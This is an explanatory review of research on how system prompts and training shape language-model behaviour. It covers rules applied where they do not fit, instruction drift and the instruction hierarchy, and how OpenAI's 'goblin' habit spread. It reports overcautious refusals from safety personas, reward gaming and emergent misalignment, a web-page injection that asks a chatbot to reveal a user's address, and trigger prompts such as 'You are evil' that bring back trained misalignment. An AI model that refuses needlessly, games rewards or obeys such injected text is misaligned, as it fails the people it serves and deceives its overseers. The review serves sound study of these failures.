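During training, too, a judge given a rule and a reply can easily see whether the reply follows the rule, but may not notice that the rule didn't apply. If training rewards following a rule more reliably than it penalizes following it where it doesn't apply, the model will learn to follow the rule when in doubt.

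Some results fit this explanation. Hu and colleagues found that a safety persona increased refusals more in models with more training in following system prompts, and these models also lost more accuracy on MMLU. In Rodríguez Salgado's test, larger models usually followed the consistency rule despite the harm more often than smaller models from the same developer. For example, the rates were 98% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 96% for GPT-5.5 and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano.

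But a model can follow instructions well without over-applying them. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use relevant memories properly in 2% of cases and let irrelevant ones affect its responses in 18%. Grok 4's failure rates were 5% and 86%. Across the 18 models tested, the two rates were only weakly related. Restraint seems to be a separate skill that developers can train.

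### Conditions, reasons and rules on demand

The simplest remedy is to write the limits into the rule. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this with five models by changing the instructions about memories. Telling models to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced intrusions but also suppressed useful personalization. Of the prompts they compared, one produced by an automated search balanced the two best. It told the model to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones, and never to treat the user's opinions as fact. But the search used examples from the same benchmark and the judge's explanations of its scores, so the prompt may work less well elsewhere.

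Stating an instruction's limits also works only with a capable model. Luz de Araujo and colleagues added an instruction that a persona's irrelevant traits should not affect the quality of the answer. It made the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, more robust to names and colours in the persona. Over all nine models together, it did not improve robustness, and it reduced the benefit of expert personas. The results were similar when the model first answered without the persona and then revised its answer in character.

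Giving the reason for a rule should help with cases that no list of conditions covers. If the garden centre explains that some plants poison cats, the model can work out that a plastic fern needs no warning. Anthropic's guide *Prompting best practices* recommends explaining the motivation behind instructions, but gives no measured comparison. Anthropic's work on teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour is about training, so it can't show whether a reason in a prompt keeps the model from applying a rule too broadly.

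The third remedy is to leave a rule or a memory out of the prompt until a request calls for it. This has the strongest measured effect on intrusions, and also the clearest cost. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two filters, one that kept only memories similar enough to the question and one in which a second model chose them. These are the average failure rates in percent:

| Filter | Irrelevant memory intrudes | Sycophancy | Relevant memory not fully used |
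|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 88 | 19–20 |
| Similarity of at least 60% | 0 | 14 | 97 |
| Chosen by a second model | 31 | Nearly unchanged | 27 |

The strict filter prevented intrusions mainly by removing almost everything. The second model made a more reasonable trade-off, but it still faced the original problem of deciding what was relevant, and it often decided wrongly. Grouping memories under headings, as Hannoon and colleagues did, is a milder change that keeps every memory in the prompt.

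Hu and colleagues applied the same idea to personas through training. Their model answered questions with and without an expert persona, judged which answer was better, and learned from the cases where the persona had helped. A small switch turns the learned behaviour on for similar requests, and the original model handles the rest. They report better style and safety with no loss of accuracy on knowledge questions. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so someone typing instructions into an app can't use it.

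Removing one line at a time and retesting is a slow but informative way to check a system prompt that has to stay in place. Anthropic found the problem with its brevity rule this way, and it now repeats the procedure with a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt. Its earlier tests had missed the problem, so the choice of tests matters as much as the procedure.

### Whether to keep a personal system prompt

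Many chatbots let users write standing instructions, and people disagree about whether these help. A popular prompt guide on Reddit in June 2023 included the line "Act as a {role}". Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that such a line is usually harmless and sometimes useful if the expertise matches the task. Hu and colleagues advise against using any persona for factual questions. Users write standing instructions before they know what they will ask, so the instructions can't match every task.

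There is a good case for including preferences that apply to nearly every answer, such as a language or a unit of measurement, since the user would otherwise have to repeat them in each conversation. Biographical details, favourite things and opinions are riskier, because they are irrelevant to most questions and the memory tests show that models readily bring them in anyway. A user can check for this by asking the same few ordinary questions with the personal prompt on and off, including some on subjects it doesn't mention, and comparing the answers.

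## Why instructions fail in long prompts and long conversations

Instructions can also have too little effect, especially when a prompt contains many of them. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there, but most chatbots recommended walking.

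Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried to fix this with four thinking steps, in a version of the question where the distance was 100 metres. The steps, called STAR, come from advice on job interviews: describe the Situation, state the Task, choose an Action that achieves it, and give the Result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always recommended walking when it had no system prompt, but with the steps it recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. The improvement seems to have come from the Task line, which was mainly about the car in all 17 correct replies and about the person in the three wrong ones.

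Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), moved the same steps into the system prompt of InterviewMate, an app that suggests answers during job interviews. That prompt had more than 60 lines, including a profile of the applicant and rules about style, length and exact numbers.

| Model | System prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0 of 20 |
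| Sonnet 4.5 | Expert role | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Expert role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Expert role and the four steps (10 lines) | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | The same 10 lines | 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate prompt with the four steps, first profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | InterviewMate prompt with the four steps, second profile | 6 of 20 |

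### Committing to an answer too early

Jo thinks the model failed because it gave its answer before its reasoning, and attributes that order to the InterviewMate prompt's instruction to "lead with specifics, not generalities". In a separate manual test, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, noted that the user has to drive the car there, and ended with "Drive your car to the wash."

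The order matters because a model's own words become part of its input. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. The probability of the whole reply is

$$p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r) \quad \text{or} \quad p(a \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, a)$$

depending on whether the reasoning or the answer comes first. If the answer comes first, it depends only on the prompt, and the written steps cannot improve it. They also have "Walk" in their input, which makes an argument for walking more likely. The model can still correct itself later, as it did here, but someone reading the reply as it appears will see the wrong answer first.

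Tests on other tasks give mixed support for this explanation. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which can settle on a final answer before finishing the reasoning that precedes it in the text. Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy on all three models tested than delaying part of the reasoning by the same amount. But the form the models had to fill in made them settle on an answer earlier than usual, so the benefit may be smaller without the form.

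*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found nearly the opposite for GPT-4 on questions about documents. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it answered before explaining, and the order made a significant difference on three of five datasets. Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference. Perhaps the order matters less when the answer is already in a document than when the model has to work out an unstated condition.

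### Other explanations for the car wash result

Jo's follow-up used one question and one family of models, with extended thinking switched off. No trial removed only the instruction to lead with specifics. The InterviewMate prompt asks for 30 to 60 words in most answers, which leaves little room for four steps, and it casts the model as a job applicant in an interview. Either the length limit or the role could have caused the failure. Jo also cites "Point first" as an answer-first instruction, but that phrase is not in the prompt printed with the study.

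The scores give reason to doubt that early commitment was the main problem. Both versions of the InterviewMate prompt had the same rules about order, yet one scored 0 out of 20 and the other 6, so the applicant's profile mattered too. If early commitment were the main problem, most wrong replies should look like the manual test, where the model said "Walk" and then identified the need for the car in its steps. None of the 20 replies with the first profile mentioned that need. Seven did with the second profile, and five of those still didn't count as correct. Early commitment could explain those five, but in most of the failures the model seems to have skipped steps or carried them out badly.

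The 100 correct answers also don't show that the steps helped Sonnet 4.6, because Jo didn't test that model without them. The newer model may be better at the question than Sonnet 4.5.

The steps did not help a smaller model. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gave the question to Qwen3-8B. The model recommended walking in 85% of its replies without a system prompt and in 100% with the four steps, whether built-in reasoning was on or off.

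Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to look for a preference before Qwen stated one. Just before the recommendation, the second model detected "walk" in 15 of 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. The samples are small, but they suggest that a model can lean towards an answer before writing it, in which case telling it to reason first may only delay the wrong answer.

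A model's preference can also change as it reasons. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut off three open models' reasoning at different points and had them continue several times from each cut. At the start, the continuations often led to different answers. The share that led to the original answer typically reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning, with a jump when the model first tried part of a solution. An instruction about how to reason therefore has time to work, at least on problems with several valid solutions.

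Models may prefer walking because the question mentions a short distance, which *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls salience bias. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For each distance $d$, they calculated

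$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

which is positive when the model prefers walking. The two curves had nearly the same shape, but the one for the car wash was lower by between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. Even the smallest shift multiplies the odds of driving by about seven. At short distances, however, the preference for walking was stronger still, and six of the seven models switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models were taking the purpose of the trip into account, but not enough.

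Li and colleagues also tested whether thinking steps help with such questions in general. They wrote 100 pairs of questions in which changing one fact reverses the right answer, such as whether the object to be moved is a couch or a lamp. This catches a model that always picks the more cautious option. They measured selectivity as

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often the model picks the cautious option when the hidden condition applies, and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the condition doesn't apply. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

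They tested three prompts on four models. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another to list the necessary conditions, and the third to break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations brought a statistically significant gain, of 0.041. Listing conditions lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity, because the model then applied conditions that weren't there. But the models had to give their choice on the first line of the reply, so a model without a separate chain of thought could not follow the steps before answering. The test design may therefore have caused the problem that Jo describes.

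### How many instructions a model can follow

A prompt with many rules can fail even if the model rarely breaks any single rule. Suppose it follows each rule 98% of the time and its failures are independent. The probability that it follows all 20 rules in a prompt is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so one reply in three breaks at least one rule. With 50 rules, the figure falls to 36%.

Some rules are much harder to follow than others. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o avoided forbidden words 95% of the time when that was its only instruction, but produced the right number of paragraphs 87% of the time and the right number of sentences only 73% of the time. If the failures are independent, GPT-4o would follow all three rules in a single prompt about 60% of the time.

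In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had newer models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Five rules, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs, were the same each time, and each of the others told the model to include or avoid a certain word. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule. The last column is the per-rule success rate that would produce Sonnet 5's result if failures were independent.

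| Rules | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | Implied rate per rule, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.0 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 99.4 |
| 20 | 59.4 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 98.6 |
| 40 | 11.9 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 96.5 |
| 80 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | – |

The implied rate of following each rule falls as the number of rules grows, although the added rules were generally easier than the first five. A fixed failure rate per rule therefore doesn't explain the whole decline. If Sonnet 5 had kept following each rule 96.5% of the time, about nine of its 160 essays with 80 rules would have followed all of them, but none did.

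Tests that count the share of rules followed give much higher scores. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best model included 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, while weaker models such as Llama 4 Scout started dropping words almost immediately as the list grew.

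Those limits are now out of date for this task. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post by Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, describes a 2026 rerun. The newest models had no trouble with 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included just over half of 2,000.

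A list of keywords is weak evidence for Arize's conclusion that prompts can now be extremely detailed. Even at 99%, about 50 of the 5,000 words are missing, so the report would fail Eliav's stricter test. Keywords are also unusually easy instructions to follow. They all have the same form and rarely conflict, and because they apply to every report, the model never has to determine whether one is relevant.

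Mu and colleagues tested rules that did require such a decision. They added 1 to 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that" to the system prompt of a text-adventure game. As the number of rules rose, the pass rates of all five models approached zero, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The prompts had no conflicting instructions or long documents to make the task harder. Real system prompts from two public collections contained an average of 5.1 checkable rules, so many have far fewer than 20. The models tested are also at least a generation old, and the keyword results suggest that newer ones would do better.

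*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) removed the differences in difficulty by using rules that each replace one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When the text contained as many words to replace as possible, the number fell to 18 or 19. A model's limit therefore depends on how often the rules apply as well as on how many there are.

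Splitting a task helps only if the model follows each rule more reliably in a shorter list. At a constant 98% per rule, four calls with five rules each would succeed just as often as one call with 20. Sonnet 5's per-rule rate was higher with fewer rules, so four rounds of 10 rules would succeed about 77% of the time ($0.938^4$), compared with 24% for 40 rules at once. This is a best case, because a later round could undo the work of an earlier one. A checking step can also help. If it repairs half of all failures, the per-rule rate rises from 98% to 99%, and the success rate for 20 rules rises from 67% to 82%.

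### Rules that clash

Some failures occur because no reply could follow all the rules, not because the model forgot them. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 instructions about format, length, wording and content. At 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%, down from about 96% for a single instruction.

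The instructions were drawn at random from a pool of 22, and many were incompatible. One set a maximum of 50 words and another a minimum of 150, and about 82% of possible sets of 20 include both. The instruction to reply in JSON was incompatible with nine others. In one case with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which broke four other rules, including one for a heading and one for a summary line. Much of the decline therefore reflects contradictory prompts more than a limit on how many rules the models could track.

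Anand and Chattaraj also tested every pair of instructions, and compared how often a model followed both with what independence would predict:

$$P(A \wedge B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

Of the 231 pairs, 15 were logically impossible. Roughly one in ten of the others failed significantly more often than predicted, even though a reply could have followed both instructions. For example, Sonnet never wrote exactly five bullet points and included a section on assumptions in the same reply. It may have used bullet points in that section too, which would have taken the total above five.

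As a remedy, they had Sonnet rewrite each set of instructions once, as a checklist grouped by type, with a note on which rule takes priority in a conflict. This raised the share of rules followed by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet. Reordering the rules or adding more text hardly helped the two weaker models. Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini followed only 32% of the largest sets. Rewriting can help a model handle contradictory rules but cannot make them compatible, whereas a person can remove the conflict by deleting one of them.

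### Instructions from earlier in the conversation

An instruction that works in the first reply may become less effective over a long conversation, which researchers call drift. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, using instructions taken from real conversations, such as a demand that every reply be snarky. The table gives the average fall in accuracy between the first and last turns. A reply counts as accurate only if it follows every instruction in force.

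| Instructions | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, given in the first turn | 26% |
| Three, given together in the first turn | 38% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% |
| A random mixture of added and replaced instructions | 27% |

The third row partly reflects the growing number of instructions, since those conversations started with only one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single instruction and 40% when instructions accumulated.

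A judging model decided whether each reply complied. In a separate check, it wrongly rejected 11.5% of replies written to follow their instruction. At that rate, even a perfect model might score only about 69% with three instructions. These errors make the absolute scores too low, but they shouldn't cause a decline from one turn to the next unless the judge gets worse on later replies.

When the user replaced an instruction, accuracy returned to its first-turn level. A model can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, and the problem is the age of the old one. But accuracy fell faster after the replacement than it had before. The model may have been imitating its earlier replies, which followed the previous instruction.

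One common explanation is that other text dilutes the attention weight on the instruction. Suppose the instruction has a 0.10 share of the attention weight, and the rest of the input grows to ten times its length with tokens that score similarly. The share then falls to

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 10 \times 0.90} \approx 0.011$$

Attention weights alone don't measure influence, though, and models can learn to resist drift. *DIAL* (2026) trained models to follow style instructions at adjustable strengths, using only single replies. By the tenth turn, the model's overall score was 0.75, while a version trained with earlier conversation turns stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. At least some drift therefore comes from training on short examples.

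Drift from the original instruction may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) models it as a random process that stays within limits, so a conversation can settle at a stable distance from the instruction. A developer would then need to know how far away a model settles as well as how fast it drifts.

Coding agents have a similar problem with files of standing project instructions. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 complied with an instruction in such a file 54.9% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 12.8 percentage points more often. Without the file, Opus complied in none of 544 cases, so the instruction had a large effect but was still too unreliable to depend on.

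### Reminders at the moment of use

The simplest remedy for drift is to repeat the instruction just before the model needs it. Kutomanov's survey describes a test called MMMT-IF, in which requirements accumulated over up to 20 turns and the share that three models followed fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised that share by an average of 22.3 percentage points, so the models could evidently meet many of the requirements they had been missing.

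The survey also covers an experiment that combined format rules with demanding tasks, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Adding the task lowered compliance by 2% to 21%, and by up to 50% for rules about the end of the answer. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, compared different kinds of reminder. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four judging models rated the students' symptoms every four turns. Each reminder stayed in the input for one reply only. These are the reductions in the rate of drift, compared with no reminder:

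| Reminder | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
| The whole persona prompt again | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about the behaviour that had drifted | 87% |

Repeating the full text worked better than referring back to it, although Leins and colleagues call this advantage tentative. Reminding the model only after drift appeared worked no better than reminding it on a fixed schedule, so a developer can use the fixed schedule, which is simpler.

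The 87% figure probably exaggerates the benefit of specific reminders. Another model wrote them using the judges' ratings on 18 symptoms and a target for each. The judges then used the same 18 ratings to measure drift, so the reminders addressed exactly what the test measured. They might do less for parts of the persona that the ratings don't cover. Even so, the result supports naming the behaviour that needs correcting, because a general reminder leaves the model to work out what has gone wrong.

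### Position in the prompt

Repeating an instruction has more consistent support than changing its position. Studies in Kutomanov's survey found that models retrieve information best from the beginning or end of a long input. But for lists of required words, GPT-4 favoured early items and Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models were more likely to omit later keywords, mostly in lists of about 150 to 200 keywords. In much longer lists, failures were spread more evenly.

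Putting rules in the user message instead of the system prompt has no consistent effect on how well models follow them. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, it raised the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash followed by 8.7 points. Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

Eliav also asked about single facts in an invented encyclopedia, and all five models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly with up to about 64,000 tokens of text. The same models often failed to follow 40 rules in a short prompt, so finding text in a long input is not the main difficulty in these tests.

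But a question about a named solar system or guild shares a word with the passage that answers it, while a standing instruction often shares no words with the user's request. For example, a customer's question about roses doesn't mention pet safety. Kutomanov's survey also includes a test without such shared words, in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. A model might therefore find an instruction easily when asked about it and still fail to use it when it applies.

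### When long reasoning gets in the way

Reasoning usually helps a model keep track of a list. The two best models in the original keyword test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were both reasoning models. But a long chain of thought can also leave too little of the output limit for the answer. In Arize's rerun, Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that, it sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

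Eliav found a related failure in Gemini 3.5 Flash. When 40 rules were written as ordinary prose instead of plain lines, the share of rules the model followed fell by 18.1 percentage points. Many of the failed replies contained no essay, only what looked like the end of an internal check of the rules. The other four models showed no such collapse, so reasoning about rules doesn't generally have this effect.

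An output limit can also make reasoning look more useful than it is. When Jo first ran Qwen3-8B with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 31 replies stopped during the reasoning and gave no answer, so reasoning seemed to reduce the number of wrong car wash answers. The apparent benefit disappeared with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

Length might weaken instructions even when everything fits in the context window. Kutomanov describes a test in which models had to write answers of 16,000 tokens or more and meet requirements for particular parts of the text. Compliance dropped noticeably after about 4,000 tokens. A long chain of thought puts a similar distance between an instruction and the final answer, although the test measured long answers, not long reasoning.

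A cognitive-style prompt can also fail by controlling the answer but not the reasoning, as in one of Jo's examples from Qwen. The system prompt required the four steps, but in its chain of thought the model treated the question as a matter of preference and compared walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly considered where the car was, then moved on. The visible answer still followed the required format and gave "Walk to the car wash" as the Action. One example can't show how common this is, but it means that a neatly structured answer is poor evidence that a reasoning model followed the structure in its reasoning.

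### Which instruction should win

When instructions conflict, the instruction hierarchy ranks system instructions above user instructions, and user instructions above text from tools. If a company's system prompt restricts a chatbot to gardening and a user asks for legal advice, the chatbot should follow the restriction. If it opens a web page containing an instruction to reveal the user's address, it should ignore that instruction.

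Models don't apply this ranking reliably. Jo's review of earlier work notes that without specific training, models treat instructions from all sources alike. It also reports GPT-4o's results on Control Illusion, the benchmark of conflicting format demands that Zeng and colleagues used to test V-Steer. GPT-4o followed the higher-ranking instruction only 63.8% of the time, even when the prompt stressed which one had priority. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion had more influence than the system and user roles. On IHEval, the best open model resolved 48% of conflicts correctly. These results are for models from 2025 or earlier.

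Mu and colleagues moved format rules from the user message to the system prompt, where they didn't conflict with anything. Models that had followed the rules in the user message did not always follow them in the system prompt. A low score in a conflict can therefore mean that the model gave the system instruction too little weight to begin with, rather than that it ranked the user's instruction higher.

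Mu and colleagues built a test from 14 real system prompts to separate these cases. Its 239 handwritten user messages either fit the system prompt or conflict with it. Another 504 test cases put 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, into the conversation to see whether the model abandons its original role. Mu and colleagues found that training on realistic examples considerably improved how well models kept to their system prompts. They still conclude that no current method makes models robust.

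Later training results are also encouraging but limited. Kutomanov's survey describes a set of 1,645 dialogues written by experts, covering complex requests, instructions carried over many turns and system prompts. On average, GPT-5 met every requirement in 77.9% of them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded Llama 4 Maverick only for meeting all the requirements raised its score by 6.7 percentage points.

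Even if a model applied the hierarchy perfectly, it could not use it to resolve the conflict in the InterviewMate prompt. The four steps and the rule to lead with specifics were both in the system prompt, so they had equal rank. The person who wrote the prompt has to resolve the conflict, for example by telling the model to finish the four steps before it recommends anything. Jo did not test that change.

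## How behaviour trained under one prompt spreads to others

A persona that exists only in a system prompt disappears when the developer deletes the prompt, because the prompt didn't change the model's parameters. Training does change them, and the model uses the same parameters in every conversation, so a habit learned under one system prompt can appear under another or with none. This effect is called training transfer.

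### The goblin habit

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to count those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

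The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The Nerdy system prompt described an enthusiastic, playful mentor and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". No creatures appear in the published parts of the prompt, so semantic leakage from a word in it is unlikely to be the cause.

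Nerdy conversations produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". To compare the rates, divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Responses written with the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses. Part of that gap could come from the users, since people who pick a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games.

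The next check avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to sort outputs from reinforcement learning by whether they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. It also doesn't prove that the word itself earned the extra points, because an answer with a goblin in it may be more playful in other ways. Scoring the same answers again with the goblins edited out would show whether the word was responsible.

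The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it could not directly explain why the model mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. As mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

The company measured the concentration of goblins, how much the reward favoured them and the parallel rise, and inferred that Nerdy training had caused the rise in other conversations. The inference is reasonable, but a different reward or dataset that favoured creature words everywhere would have produced the same parallel curves. The direct test would be a training run without the Nerdy reward and with everything else unchanged, which the company doesn't report.

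### Why GPT-5.5 had the habit too

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality, but its answers mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4's had, even with Nerdy conversations excluded. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

The behaviour probably spread through the reuse of model outputs. The reward made goblins more common in the text that the model wrote during training, and developers then used some of that text as examples for supervised training. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised training data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

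The search found the material but doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused examples still had the Nerdy prompt in front of them. Without that prompt, they would have trained the model to mention goblins in ordinary conversations. GPT-5.5 may also have been trained with the Nerdy reward itself, since a model can be trained on a personality that isn't included at launch.

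When OpenAI employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction against them to Codex's prompt. Such an instruction can make the words rarer where it is present, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so it has no effect in an app that runs GPT-5.5 with a different prompt. Because the instruction is fixed, it also applies when a programmer is writing a game about goblins, though OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the creatures back. For later training, the company removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

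### Why a trained habit spreads by default

A simplified model of the goblin habit helps explain the spread. Let $p$ be the probability that a response mentions a goblin, and let $z$ be 1 if the Nerdy prompt is present and 0 if it isn't:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + n z$$

Here $b$ is the model's general tendency to mention goblins, and $n$ is what the Nerdy prompt adds. Every rewarded response comes from a conversation with the Nerdy prompt, where raising $b$ earns as much reward as raising $n$. Training will usually raise both, and any increase in $b$ also makes goblin mentions more likely in every conversation without the prompt.

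Suppose goblins appear in 78 of every 100,000 Nerdy responses and 1 of every 100,000 others. If training triples the odds by raising $b$ alone, the numbers become 234 and 3. If it also raises $n$ by the same amount, they become about 700 and 3. In the first case, the rate grows by the same factor in both kinds of conversation. OpenAI's measurements show this pattern, which suggests that training mostly changed what all prompts share.

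To confine the habit to one prompt, training would have to raise $n$ while keeping $b$ low. Training favours that outcome only if the data also include conversations without the prompt in which mentioning goblins lowers the score. A real model has billions of parameters instead of two, but it can also learn the general habit if its training data lack those conversations.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

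A system prompt can also keep a trait from spreading. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. Take training examples whose answers show both a wanted and an unwanted trait.
2. In front of each example, put a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. Leave the questions and answers unchanged.
3. Train the model on these examples in the usual way.
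4. Use the trained model without that system prompt.

The simplest test used grade-school mathematics problems, with every answer written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary training on these examples taught GPT-4.1 both traits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt was "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

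The more serious use is against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start to express hostility towards people. Tan and colleagues produced the effect with separate datasets of insecure code, answers that gamed their grading, and only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general misalignment. The models kept the narrow traits, such as writing insecure code, which the prompt had not asked for.

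The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. Supervised training adjusts the parameters more when an example was improbable to begin with. For a simple choice between answering in Spanish and answering in English, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of Spanish, and the push towards Spanish is proportional to $1-p$. These probabilities are invented:

| Prompt during training | Probability of Spanish | Loss | Push towards Spanish |
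|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the prompt, the push is about 20 times smaller. The model still learns capitals because the prompt does not make them any more likely.

Tan and colleagues tested this with a prompt whose effect they had created. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers preceded by "You are Alice", and the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first round of training, German spread to Bob as well, despite the Alice prompt. In a similar test with capital letters in place of German, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

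Some of their other results fit less well. Training on number lists generated by a model with a preference for owls raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Prompts about loving owls and hating owls both prevented this increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the prompt's instruction.

If surprise is the right explanation, it also explains why inoculation and the Nerdy training had different results, even though both kept a system prompt in place throughout. The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness and did not make goblins likely, so the habit had to come from changes to the parameters. Tan and colleagues studied only supervised training, and reinforcement learning works differently because a reward can keep strengthening a behaviour that the prompt already makes common. *Inoculation Adapters*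 (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that inoculation reduced the general misalignment caused by gaming rewards by 75–90% in a company's actual reinforcement learning, so the method can work there too.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

An inoculated model can still have the trait. The inoculated models that Tan and colleagues trained on insecure code were almost never misaligned with no system prompt, or with one describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" each brought back some of it.

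Something similar happened in models trained on examples where the user asked for insecure code in order to teach. These models behaved well by default, but adding "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" made them misaligned a small fraction of the time. The original model showed no misalignment with the same sentence, so the training must have caused the misalignment in the others.

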